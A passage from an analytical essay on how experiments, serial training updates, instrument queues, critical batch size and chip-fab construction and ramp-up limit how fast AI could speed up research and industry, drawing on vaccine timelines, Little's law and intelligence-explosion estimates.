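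He also considers the objection that an AI might need little practice because it had become very good at learning on the job. He replies that researchers couldn't tell which way of learning was best without testing each one on a wide range of real problems. This reply seems the weakest part of his case. Code, games, mathematics and existing scientific data already provide a wide range of problems, and people learn to fly aircraft even though they didn't evolve to fly. Such an AI would still have to learn the facts of each new situation, but it might need five rounds of practice where a person needs fifty.

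Some practice can also happen in parallel. A company could have an AI negotiate a thousand contracts in the same month and learn from all of them. That would meet Reed's demand for contact with the real world in only one round. Parallel practice would help less with running a company, where the effects of a bad decision may take years to appear and the next decision depends on them. Reed's conclusion therefore depends on how much of a skill existing data and simulations can teach, and on how long it takes to find out in the real world whether the AI has learned the rest.

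## What extra copies can do while a test runs

When existing data and simulations can't settle a question, someone has to run a test. Suppose a laboratory has only one bench, or set of equipment, and can't get another for now. Its copies of an AI model can think of far more tests than it can carry out. While a test runs, for example while cells grow, copies that would otherwise be idle can do other useful work, although some of it saves much less time than it seems to.

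### Planning for every result

In the ten-round project, each round has three weeks of waiting and, at human pace, three weeks of thinking. Suppose each test has 20 possible results. While the cells grow, 20 groups of copies can each assume a different result and plan the experiment that should follow it. When the real result arrives, the laboratory takes the matching plan and starts the next round that day. The project then takes 33 weeks instead of 60, even if no copy thinks faster than a person. (The first experiment still needs its three weeks of planning.)

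Copies that think 100 times faster gain almost nothing from planning ahead, because it removes only the thinking time between rounds, which for them adds up to less than two days over the whole project.

Planning for each possible result takes few resources, because the copies only have to write more plans, whereas the chemist in the branching-path example had to run an experiment for every possibility. The copies need to look just one round ahead, because they can plan the following round during the next wait. If a result turns up that nobody planned for, the bench sits idle while the copies think. That delay lasts three weeks at human pace and about five hours at 100 times that pace.

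AI agents that work on computers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they spend a lot of time waiting for websites and programs to respond. In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues had a faster model guess an agent's next action and start it early, keeping the result only if the agent then chose the same action. Up to 55% of the guesses were right, but the delays fell by at most 20%. This is probably partly because, as *AOSpec* (2026) explains, starting an action while the agent is still deciding on it can save no more than the deciding time or the waiting time, whichever is shorter. For the fast copies in the cell project, the most this could save is about five hours per three-week round.

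Many results also depend on things an agent can't see, such as which other programs are running. *AOSpec* therefore has the agent try the action in an isolated copy of the system instead of predicting the result. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) excludes actions with irreversible effects. A biologist can split a flask of cells to try two things at once, but can't copy a patient to do the same.

### Starting the next stage early

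Guessing ahead saves more time when the laboratory acts on the guesses. In the 17-day round described earlier, DNA takes ten days to arrive, cloning takes three and measurement takes four. If the researcher orders DNA for the five most likely next experiments when she starts cloning, it arrives three days after her result. If one of the five guesses is right, she can start cloning again ten days after she last started, instead of 17, but she has paid for four orders she doesn't use.

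COVID-19 vaccine developers did this on a huge scale in 2020. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, a new vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, and laboratory work, trials, large-scale manufacture and licensing mostly happen one after another. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took just over 11 months.

| Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
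| 13 January | 2 | Researchers finish the vaccine's design |
| 7 February | 27 | Moderna completes the first batch for trials |
| 16 March | 65 | Phase 1 begins |
| 1 May | 111 | Moderna announces a deal for large-scale manufacture |
| 18 May | 128 | First phase 1 results, from eight people |
| 29 May | 139 | Phase 2 begins |
| 27 July | 198 | Phase 3 begins |
| 30 November | 324 | Phase 3 shows 94% efficacy |
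| 18 December | 342 | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Most of these dates come from *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, by Moderna's president, Hoge (2021). The design date comes from Clinical Trials Arena, and the date of the manufacturing deal comes from Flagship Pioneering, an investment firm that backed Moderna.

The design took two of the 342 days, so an AI that produced it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The design was quick because Moderna had been working on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, and biologists had already learned from related viruses how to hold the spike protein, the vaccine's target, in the right shape.

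Most of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between stages. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report on the government's vaccine programme, one company spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of its usual six months. Moderna enrolled its last phase 2 volunteers less than three weeks before phase 3 began. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on studies of earlier vaccines of the same type. Moderna also arranged large-scale manufacture 17 days before it announced any trial results, and delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of December.

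Phase 3 still took 144 days from its first volunteer to authorisation, or 42% of the total. Volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of follow-up, which together account for roughly three months. Enough volunteers also had to catch the disease. The final analysis counted 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group. Infections were surging in the United States, and at half the infection rate, reaching 196 cases would have taken about twice as long. Scaling up production also took time. The programme's scientific head had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury says was about ten times too high.

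Skipping phase 3 would have been risky. CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and in 2021 its trial showed only 47% efficacy. Scientists could suggest reasons, such as the lower dose, but didn't know which was right.

Starting stages early can waste a lot of money. 1619 Education reports that the US programme put more than $10 billion into eight vaccine candidates, much of it for doses that companies might have had to throw away. The waste would be worse for ordinary drugs. At the success rates given earlier, starting every drug in phase 3 would mean 100 large trials instead of about 23 for the same eight approvals, and would expose many patients to drugs that a small trial would have ruled out. Even in 2020, all six companies in the US programme tested their vaccines on small groups first. Copies could make early starts cheaper by better predicting which candidates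 will fail, but wrong predictions would still waste money.

### Many projects on the same bench

A laboratory can also fill the waiting time with other projects. Suppose each three-week round needs one day on the laboratory's only microscope and 20 days in an incubator with plenty of room. One project alone would leave the microscope idle for 20 days out of 21. With 21 projects, each starting a day after the one before, the microscope is always busy and the laboratory completes 21 rounds every three weeks instead of one. Engineers call this *pipelining*. A project that needs ten rounds still takes about 30 weeks, and a 22nd project would have to wait for the microscope.

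If any one success is enough, running projects side by side can bring it much sooner. Suppose each project takes 30 weeks and independently has a 10% chance of working. If 21 run at once, there is an 89% chance that at least one has worked after 30 weeks. Running projects one after another would take ten attempts on average to get a success, or nearly six years. The US programme followed this reasoning when it backed vaccines that worked in different ways. Backing several made success much more likely, although the fastest vaccine took as long as it would have taken alone.

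Running more projects at once doesn't speed up a series in which each project needs the result of the one before. If a weapon needs a new material, then a component made from it, then a device built around the component, three 30-week projects take 90 weeks however many others the laboratory is running. Extra projects therefore help a country a lot if it wants to be ahead in a hundred technologies at once, but much less if it wants a single unfamiliar weapon before its rivals can react, unless several quite different designs would work.

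### Redesigning the slow step

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a civilisation of brilliant minds running 10,000 times faster than people would notice that experiments were slowing it down and work on shortening them. Their example is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA. The book says the project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years using better methods and equipment.

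The Human Genome Project began in October 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. The share of the genome covered rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months ending in mid-2000, before the project's final two years. The 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't sort out. Researchers completed the genome only in 2022, with machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

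New instruments clearly mattered. With the older sequencing machines, technicians had to pour a slab of gel and load the samples for every run. The machines that arrived in the late 1990s used thin tubes and automatically refilled and loaded them, so they could run around the clock. Competition also mattered. In May 1998 the founders of Celera, a new company, announced that it would sequence the genome in about three years. Within months the public project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the project. Because better machines, more money and a less demanding first target all came at about the same time, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from clever work on the bottleneck.

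The genome was also an unusually favourable case, because laboratories could cut it into pieces and read most of them in any order. The project needed throughput, which the new machines supplied.

Developing a faster test also takes lab time. Suppose a new method would cut each round from three weeks to 1.5, but needs four rounds of the old length to develop. That adds 12 weeks at the start, so the method saves time overall only if the project has more than eight rounds. A ten-round project would take 27 weeks instead of 30, while a 40-round project would take 72 instead of 120.

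Some redesigns need very little testing. In early 2021, filling vials was one of the limits on Moderna's output, and Hoge told Congress that the company planned to put up to 15 doses in each vial instead of ten. The same filling line could then produce up to 50% more doses.

### When copies make the wait longer

More copies can also slow a project down if they all want the same instrument. The basic rule is Little's law:

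N = λW

N is the average number of requests in the system, including the one on the instrument, λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days from request to result. (Textbooks usually write L instead of N.) John Little proved the formula in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (1961). Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains that it holds for any pattern of arrivals, any number of instruments and any order of service, as long as the system is stable. If requests keep arriving faster than the instrument can handle them, the queue keeps growing.

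Suppose an instrument handles 10 runs a day and each of 1,000 copies always has one request in the queue. The average wait is 1,000/10, or 100 days. With a million copies, it would be 274 years.

Waits get long even before demand exceeds capacity. Let μ be the number of runs the instrument can handle per day. If requests arrive at random and the length of runs varies randomly in a standard way (an exponential distribution), a new request finds N others ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ days, and so does the new request, which gives W = (N + 1)/μ. Replacing N with λW gives

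W = 1/(μ − λ)

For an instrument that can handle 10 runs a day, this means:

| Requests per day | Share of time in use | Average days to a result | Average requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

Going from 9 requests a day to 9.9 produces 10% more results, but each one takes ten times as long. Idle time on the instrument in a quiet morning can't be used for runs that arrive in a busy afternoon. A project with ten rounds in sequence would take 100 days instead of 10.

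Copies that coordinate can avoid much of this delay. If every run takes exactly a tenth of a day, the average wait at 9.9 requests a day drops to about five days, and if the copies also book evenly spaced times, there is no queue at all. They can also put the most urgent work first. If a tenth of the requests in the original example go ahead of the others, their results come back in about 0.2 days on average, while the rest take about 11 days instead of 10. A laboratory that knows which chain of experiments is most important can therefore keep its instrument almost fully busy without delaying that chain.

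But coordination doesn't create more capacity. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the backlog to shift to laboratory experiments as ideas become very easy to produce. They recommend checking ideas first by computer, then in small studies, and only after that at full scale. They add that AI could worsen the shortage of trial patients by designing treatments for ever narrower groups, since each trial would then take longer to fill. Vaccine makers had a similar problem with supplies in 2020. GAO reports that one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers could normally ship within a week.

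Programmers already face this kind of queue when they wait for human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had called for twice the output. As AI helped its programmers write more code, changes took longer to get from submission to acceptance, and the queue for substantive reviews never regained its earlier speed. The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of changes, down from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for reviews removes the overload, though its correlations can't show cause. Software can at least attempt a code review, but a laboratory that skipped the slow test of its drug candidates would have to guess the results.

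### How many copies one bench can use

Little's law also shows how many copies it takes to keep a bench busy. If the bench runs μ tests a day and each needs D days of human thought, copies that think s times faster than people need

copies = μ × D/s

If an instrument does 10 runs a day and each run takes three weeks of thought to plan, keeping it supplied takes 210 copies at human speed, or 2.1 at 100 times human speed. Making a plan for each of 20 possible results raises the faster figure to 42 copies, and putting ten times as much thought into every plan raises it to 420. At that rate, a million copies could keep about 2,400 such instruments supplied.

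A bench that returns one result every three weeks can use far fewer copies, about two with the same 20 plans and the same tenfold increase in thought. More copies are worth having only if more thought keeps improving the choice of test, or if they can find a faster method without taking up too much of the bench's time.

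## AI training runs and experiments

AI research, like biology, involves waiting for experiments to finish. Many AI experiments are training runs, which take anything from minutes to months. A large run consists of many thousands of steps that have to happen in order.

### Why training is serial

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, a computer gives the model a batch of text and measures how badly it predicts each next piece (the *loss*). The computer then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss (the *gradient*), changes the weights slightly, and starts again with new text. The next gradient depends on the new weights, so the computer can't calculate it until the previous update finishes. Each update is a very short round, and the number of updates is the run's serial depth.

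Many chips can share the work of one update by each processing part of the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, much as a larger opinion poll gives a more accurate result, so each update can safely change the weights more and training needs fewer updates. Once batches are so large that any two would give nearly the same gradient, doubling the batch size doubles the work per update but barely reduces the number of updates needed.

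McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this trade-off into a formula:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

To reach a given loss, a training run needs S updates and E training examples. Smin is the smallest possible S, using very large batches, and Emin is the smallest possible E, using small batches. The *critical batch size* is Emin/Smin. At that size, a run needs 2Smin updates and 2Emin examples.

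| Batch size, compared with critical | Updates, compared with Smin | Examples, compared with Emin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a training run needs at least 100,000 updates (Smin) and each update takes ten seconds. At the critical batch size, the run takes 23 days. With ten times as many chips handling batches ten times as large, it takes just under 13 days and uses 5.5 times as much computation. Adding more chips can't bring it below 11.6 days unless each update becomes faster.

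McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified account of training and admit the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". The formula still predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on eight tasks. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of pictures for image recognition to millions of moments of play for the video game Dota 2, where each example gives very little information about which actions helped.

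### How large batches can get

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training, using copies of two language models saved at different points and continuing each with several batch sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The 2018 paper had suggested estimating it from the noise in the gradient, but for these models that estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. Merrill and colleagues then trained a model that started with a small batch, and doubled the batch size twice during training. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

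The critical batch size depends mainly on how much data the model trains on and hardly at all on how large the model is, according to both Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, and Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*. Bergsma and colleagues quote an earlier fit in which it grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. By that fit it is about 10 million tokens for a run on a trillion tokens, which means 100,000 updates. For a run on 100 trillion tokens it is about 87 million, which means 1.15 million updates. So a hundred times more data needs more than eleven times as many updates, even if the developer has all the chips it wants. (The fit comes from a model with only 302 million weights, so the second figure is a big extrapolation.)

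Many runs could use larger batches than they do. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 2 million tokens (about 5,000 updates) as with batches of 256,000 tokens (about 40,000 updates).

A better *optimizer*, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, can also raise the limit on batch size and so lower the minimum number of updates a run needs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones that treat each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. AdamW got worse with very large batches, while the newer ones still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. When the researchers used one of them, Muon, to train a 30-billion-weight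 model on 3 trillion tokens, increasing the batch from 25 million tokens to 75 million cut the run from about 120,000 updates to about 40,000, ignoring a short period of smaller batches at the start. With the larger batch, the model did about as well on general knowledge and coding, and slightly worse in mathematics.

### How fast an update can be

Each update also takes some minimum time, because the chips have to exchange results before they can continue. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a three-month run could get with the chips and methods of the time. Beyond about 10^28 operations, a hundred times more than the largest run up to then, the chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Beyond about 10^31, the run could not finish in three months, however many chips the developer had.

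A rough calculation shows where the second limit comes from. By common rules of thumb, developers train a model on 20 tokens per weight, and training takes six operations per weight per token. A run of 10^31 operations would then use almost 6 quadrillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run would need about 1.4 billion updates, and finishing it in three months would leave 5.5 milliseconds for each update. In that time, signals have to pass through every layer of the model and back. A model with 200 layers would have about 14 microseconds per layer in each direction, and just sending a message from one chip to another takes several microseconds.

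With batches of 100 million tokens, each update could take 25 times as long, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see larger batches as one of the two main ways around the limit. The other is to make models wider and shallower, so that signals pass through fewer layers in sequence. They think faster connections between chips would allow runs at most a hundred times larger.

Today's runs take far longer than this minimum. If a 90-day run has 100,000 updates, each takes about 78 seconds, thousands of times longer than the 5.5 milliseconds in the example. Most of the 90 days is therefore due to the limited number of chips.

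### How long a run should last

Developers could train for years, but they would usually do better to wait and start later. A run mostly has to stick with the chips and training methods it began with. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and the amount of useful training it can get per month grows at a rate g. A run lasting T has to start T before that date, so the training it gets is proportional to

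T × e^(−gT)

A training run that must finish by a fixed date can start early and run for longer, or start later with better hardware and algorithms. Suppose these improvements raise effective computing speed exponentially at rate g, and a run keeps the hardware and algorithms it started with. A run of length T then does an amount of effective computation proportional to Te^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. *The Longest Training Run* (2022), from the research organisation Epoch AI, made this argument and concluded that runs longer than 14 to 15 months would lose to runs that started later.

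Faster progress makes the longest sensible run shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the computation in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year. If the computing power of the chips behind each run grew that fast, the longest sensible run would be a little over eight months. If better algorithms also tripled each chip's usefulness every year, it would be less than five months. Actual runs in 2025 lasted about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although the leading developers' new models came one to two years apart. If AI researchers doubled the efficiency of training every month, the longest sensible run would fall to about six weeks.

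### When one attempt takes hours

The training described so far uses text that already exists. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. The computer has to wait for the model to make these attempts before it can adjust the weights.

An AI system learning a board game waits very little for results. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself. But an AI agent that repairs a large program may have to compile the code and run tests for hours to find out whether the repair worked. Suppose each training batch contains 1,000 attempts, most take an hour, and 1% take eight. Almost every batch will include an eight-hour attempt. If each update to the model has to wait for the whole batch, 500 updates take 167 days, compared with 21 if every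 attempt took an hour.

Unlike in ordinary training, a larger batch can make each round slower here, because it is more likely to include a very long attempt. A batch of ten attempts would include an eight-hour one only about 10% of the time. A faster model shortens the thinking time in each attempt, but not the wait for tests to run.

Developers can cut off attempts that take too long, though the model then learns nothing from the hardest tasks. They can also update the weights using whichever attempts have finished, much as an asynchronous laboratory starts new experiments without waiting for the whole batch. Attempts that finish late then come from an older version of the model, and if the model has changed a lot since, they may push the next update in the wrong direction. Neither method helps if the only useful score arrives months later, such as when the task is to run a business.

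### Learning from smaller runs

Researchers can't afford a three-month run for every idea, so they test most ideas on small models and predict what would happen with large ones. The usual tool is a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to many small runs. One that Schaipp quotes is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. It gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens. For a model 100 times larger with 100 times as much data, it gives 1.96. The second run takes 10,000 times as much computation, so if the formula holds that far, researchers can save a lot of time by not doing it.

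*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. Small runs don't need each other's results, so they can run at the same time. One public collection that Schaipp uses contains about 3,000 runs, which took nearly a million hours of chip time. On 10,000 chips, the same runs could take as little as about four days.

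Another shortcut is to reuse weights that are already trained. Merrill and colleagues needed only 2 billion tokens to test each batch size, in runs whose full budget was 600 billion, because they started from saved copies. Their test assumes that a batch size that does well over 2 billion tokens will keep doing well. Reusing weights also doesn't help researchers test a completely different model design, because they have no trained weights to start from.

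Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early, but that can lead them to the wrong choice. In the runs that Khona and colleagues report, larger batches typically looked worse at first but overtook smaller ones later in training, so someone who stopped early would have rejected the better option.

Results from small training runs also sometimes fail to hold at a larger scale. Khona and colleagues found that the original version of SOAP, the other new optimizer, made the loss jump about early in training. In a model with 621 million weights, the jumps died away and training recovered, so the problem would have seemed harmless from that run alone. In a model with 8 billion weights, the jumps ruined the run. The researchers traced the problem to the optimizer's use of out-of-date information about the gradients and fixed it.

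Schaipp gives an example where the formula fails rather than the model. The usual way to find a rule for the best batch size is to try a full range of sizes in each setting and fit the rule to the best ones. Schaipp did this with only two sizes per setting and compared the result with a published rule based on all the data. At 10 billion training tokens, the two rules roughly agree, giving batch sizes of about 360,000 and 300,000 tokens. At a trillion, they give about 0.9 million and 4.1 million. Schaipp's own formula, which also models the loss, stayed close to the published rule with the same reduced data. But the model sizes it recommended matched those from a standard scaling law only over a fairly narrow range of computation.

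Bergsma and colleagues had more success. Their rule for another training setting still worked in runs using 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest ones. So extrapolation often works, especially for the loss, but it is much less reliable for abilities that small models don't have. If a new method helps a model plan a week-long project, testing it on a model that can't plan a single afternoon's work may show no benefit. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments on much smaller models may become less informative as the best models improve.

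### Scarce chips and slow results

When people say that AI research is limited by computing power, or *compute*, they may mean that there aren't enough chips to test every idea or that each test takes too long. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, and an experiment at the critical batch size uses 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run ten experiments at once and finish them in a week, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, all ten take ten weeks.

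| Change | Experiments per week | Weeks for a chain of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times the researchers | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times the chips, for more experiments | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times the chips, for larger batches | 18 | 5.5 |
| Half as many updates per experiment | 20 | 5 |

More chips relieve the shortage completely if the company has many separate ideas to test. They help much less if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Reducing the number of updates in a training run helps in both cases, and extra researchers might find ways to do that. They could also get more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, which the second row leaves out.

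### Would experiments hold back AI researchers?

This matters most for the idea of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without new chips. Eth and Davidson think such an explosion is reasonably likely if AI can do all the research, though they aren't confident either way. They treat the fixed supply of chips and the length of training runs as two separate obstacles.

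The first affects r, their term for how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Allowing for a fixed number of chips, they put r at roughly 0.5 to 2, so progress could go either way. In support of their view, better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a large number of AI researchers could check designs for mistakes and stop runs as soon as the answer was clear. However, past researchers had ever more chips to work with, and some of their discoveries may have depended on that.

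Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers. In the first, companies could make up for a shortage of compute by adding researchers. The second accounted for how expensive experiments close to the size of the best models had become. It implied that companies needed both researchers and compute, so adding researchers alone would soon achieve little. Data from four companies is too little to settle which answer is right. Even a settled answer would not show how long a chain of experiments takes, because the estimates concern only the amount of compute.

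Eth and Davidson answer the second obstacle by arguing that training runs can get shorter. If better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Suppose the first run takes two months. If each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. If runs don't get shorter, ten of them take 20 months and each further run adds two more.

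Forethought estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI software progress. In its central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times without retraining before progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining raises that to six, because one doubling is used to halve the length of the training run, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

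A second calculation in the same note gives a much larger delay. It assumes that runs still take 100 days when AI takes over the research and software is already improving ten times faster than before. Depending on the other assumptions, the explosion then takes this long:

| Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
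| 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The two calculations differ mainly because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, while the second assumes that AI takes over suddenly. Forethought describes the work as a rough note, and the model's explosion ends when ability becomes infinite, so the ratios are more useful than the dates.

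Both answers depend on turning a gain in efficiency into an equal gain in speed. Forethought says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't spread training over enough chips, and measurements of critical batch size suggest this is a real concern. If the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the data, an algorithm that learns as much from half the data cuts the number of updates at that batch size by only about 30%. A developer might make up the difference with a smaller model, whose updates are quicker. Bergsma and colleagues find that small models trained on extra data can be the best choice when both time and compute matter. Current runs are also so far above the communication floor that developers could shorten them a lot before that floor became the main problem.

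Some improvements don't need a long training run. Eth and Davidson mention better instructions, better software around the model, and short periods of extra training. Researchers can test many of these in hours, so the length of training runs would affect a company much less if its progress came mainly from them.

Anthropic's 2026 results show that AI can greatly speed up a single task without speeding up a whole research programme nearly as much. In June, the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI had made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster. An AI working on such code can try a change, time it, and try another within minutes. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, which measures how fast its research advances rather than how fast some code runs. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did half of all research work 52 times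 faster, the whole would go slightly less than twice as fast.

Waiting for experiments could explain part of the gap, but so could a shortage of chips, which would keep good ideas waiting even if each test were quick. Progress may also be limited because people still choose the research goals and check much of the work, or because the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. The right data could also be in short supply. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed argues that AI research involves many skills that can only be learned from real experience. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says there are too few experts to design them, and that if you try to go faster, "you'll just produce slop". Davidson expects money and more efficient learning to overcome the data shortage.

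A company could tell some of these explanations apart by recording how long each project spends running experiments, waiting for free chips, and waiting for decisions. If most of the time was spent waiting for chips, more chips would help immediately. If most of it was spent on experiments that had to follow one another, the company would need shorter runs or better predictions from small runs.

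## Building and ramping up factories

If an AI company is waiting for chips and the existing chip factories, or *fabs*, are running at capacity, someone has to build another fab to increase the supply. This usually takes about two years or more. The new fab then goes through a *ramp-up*, the period between its first output and full output at the intended quality.

### From permit to first wafer

A large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, with $4 to $6 billion spent on the building and most of the rest on machines. Semiconductor Digest reports these figures from a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or about 8,750 people working full time for two years. Ten times as many people couldn't finish in ten weeks, because they would get in each other's way and concrete takes about a month to reach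 full strength.

Crews then install about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections to supplies such as power, water and gas. The most complex machines print the finest patterns on the chips. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at Samsung, assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. The owner can order machines while the building is going up, so the wait for them partly overlaps with construction.

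*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting permits and planning. Exyte's more recent figures include both.

| Place | Construction to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Permits and design to first wafers (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – |
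| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | About 20 months |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days (23 months) | 34 months (Europe) |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | – |
| Americas | 736 days (24 months) | 38 months (US) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | – |

The Taiwanese figure in the last column comes from one very large fab, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a similar average of 19 months up to handover.

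Permits explain only part of the American delay. Construction alone took an average of 665 days in the United States in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell to 675 days from 747 the decade before. Blaschitz's main explanation is that Taiwanese builders get more practice. They build fabs all the time, so they can work from drawings with half the detail. AI could probably supply a lot of that experience elsewhere, and governments could issue permits faster, so it looks possible to close most of the 18-month gap between the United States and Taiwan. It is much less clear how much of Taiwan's own 20 months could be cut.

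### Three months per wafer

A *wafer* is a thin disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once. Machines build the chips in layers. For each layer, they add material, print a pattern, etch away what isn't needed and clean the surface. Each layer sits on the one below, so the steps, a thousand or more for an advanced chip, have to happen in order. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow, puts the whole sequence at 90 days for advanced chips. Extra machines let a fab work on more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through every step.

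In a new fab, many of the finished chips don't work. The share that do is called the *yield*. If defects land on the wafer at random, a simple textbook formula gives

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.2, a small chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 82%, but a large AI chip of eight square centimetres has a yield of only 20%. Halving the number of defects raises the large chip's yield to 45%, which more than doubles the fab's useful output without any new machines.

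To find the causes of defects, engineers change a setting, run some wafers, test the chips and decide what to change next. If they wait for finished chips each time, they get only four rounds a year. The Samsung engineer's essay says this work has historically taken the most advanced fabs one to two years, enough for four to eight rounds in sequence.

Engineers can learn more from each round by splitting a *lot*, a group of up to 25 wafers that travels through the fab together. At one step they might process five wafers at each of five temperatures. At a later step they can split each group of five across five gas pressures, so one run tests all 25 combinations, as in the factorial design for cell cultures.

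They can also get some results early by measuring *test structures*, simple circuits in the gaps between chips, partway through production. If 1,000 steps are spread evenly over 90 days, a structure that is ready after step 200 can be measured after 18 days. That allows 20 rounds a year on problems in the early steps. But measuring at step 200 would miss a defect that appears at step 350 because of a change at step 50, as might happen in the essay's example. Some faults also show up only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day.

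Suppose a ramp-up needs eight rounds of 90 days, and engineers take two weeks after each to interpret the result and plan the next test. The ramp-up then takes 832 days. If the engineers thought 100 times faster, it would take 721 days. If better experiments also halved the number of rounds and each run took 30 days, it would take about four months. A 30-day run may be possible because wafers spend much of their time queueing for machines. By Little's law, a fab that keeps the same output with fewer wafers in progress finishes each one sooner. Binder assumes AI could cut the time per run to about a third.

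The Samsung engineer, who is far more pessimistic, guesses that an AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in the most advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% to about 17% or 18%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The essay explains well why engineers need real wafers, but its forecast is weak evidence. The engineer calls it a guess, wrote the essay with heavy help from an AI, and gives production of the key printing machines as 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another.

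### Experiments or output

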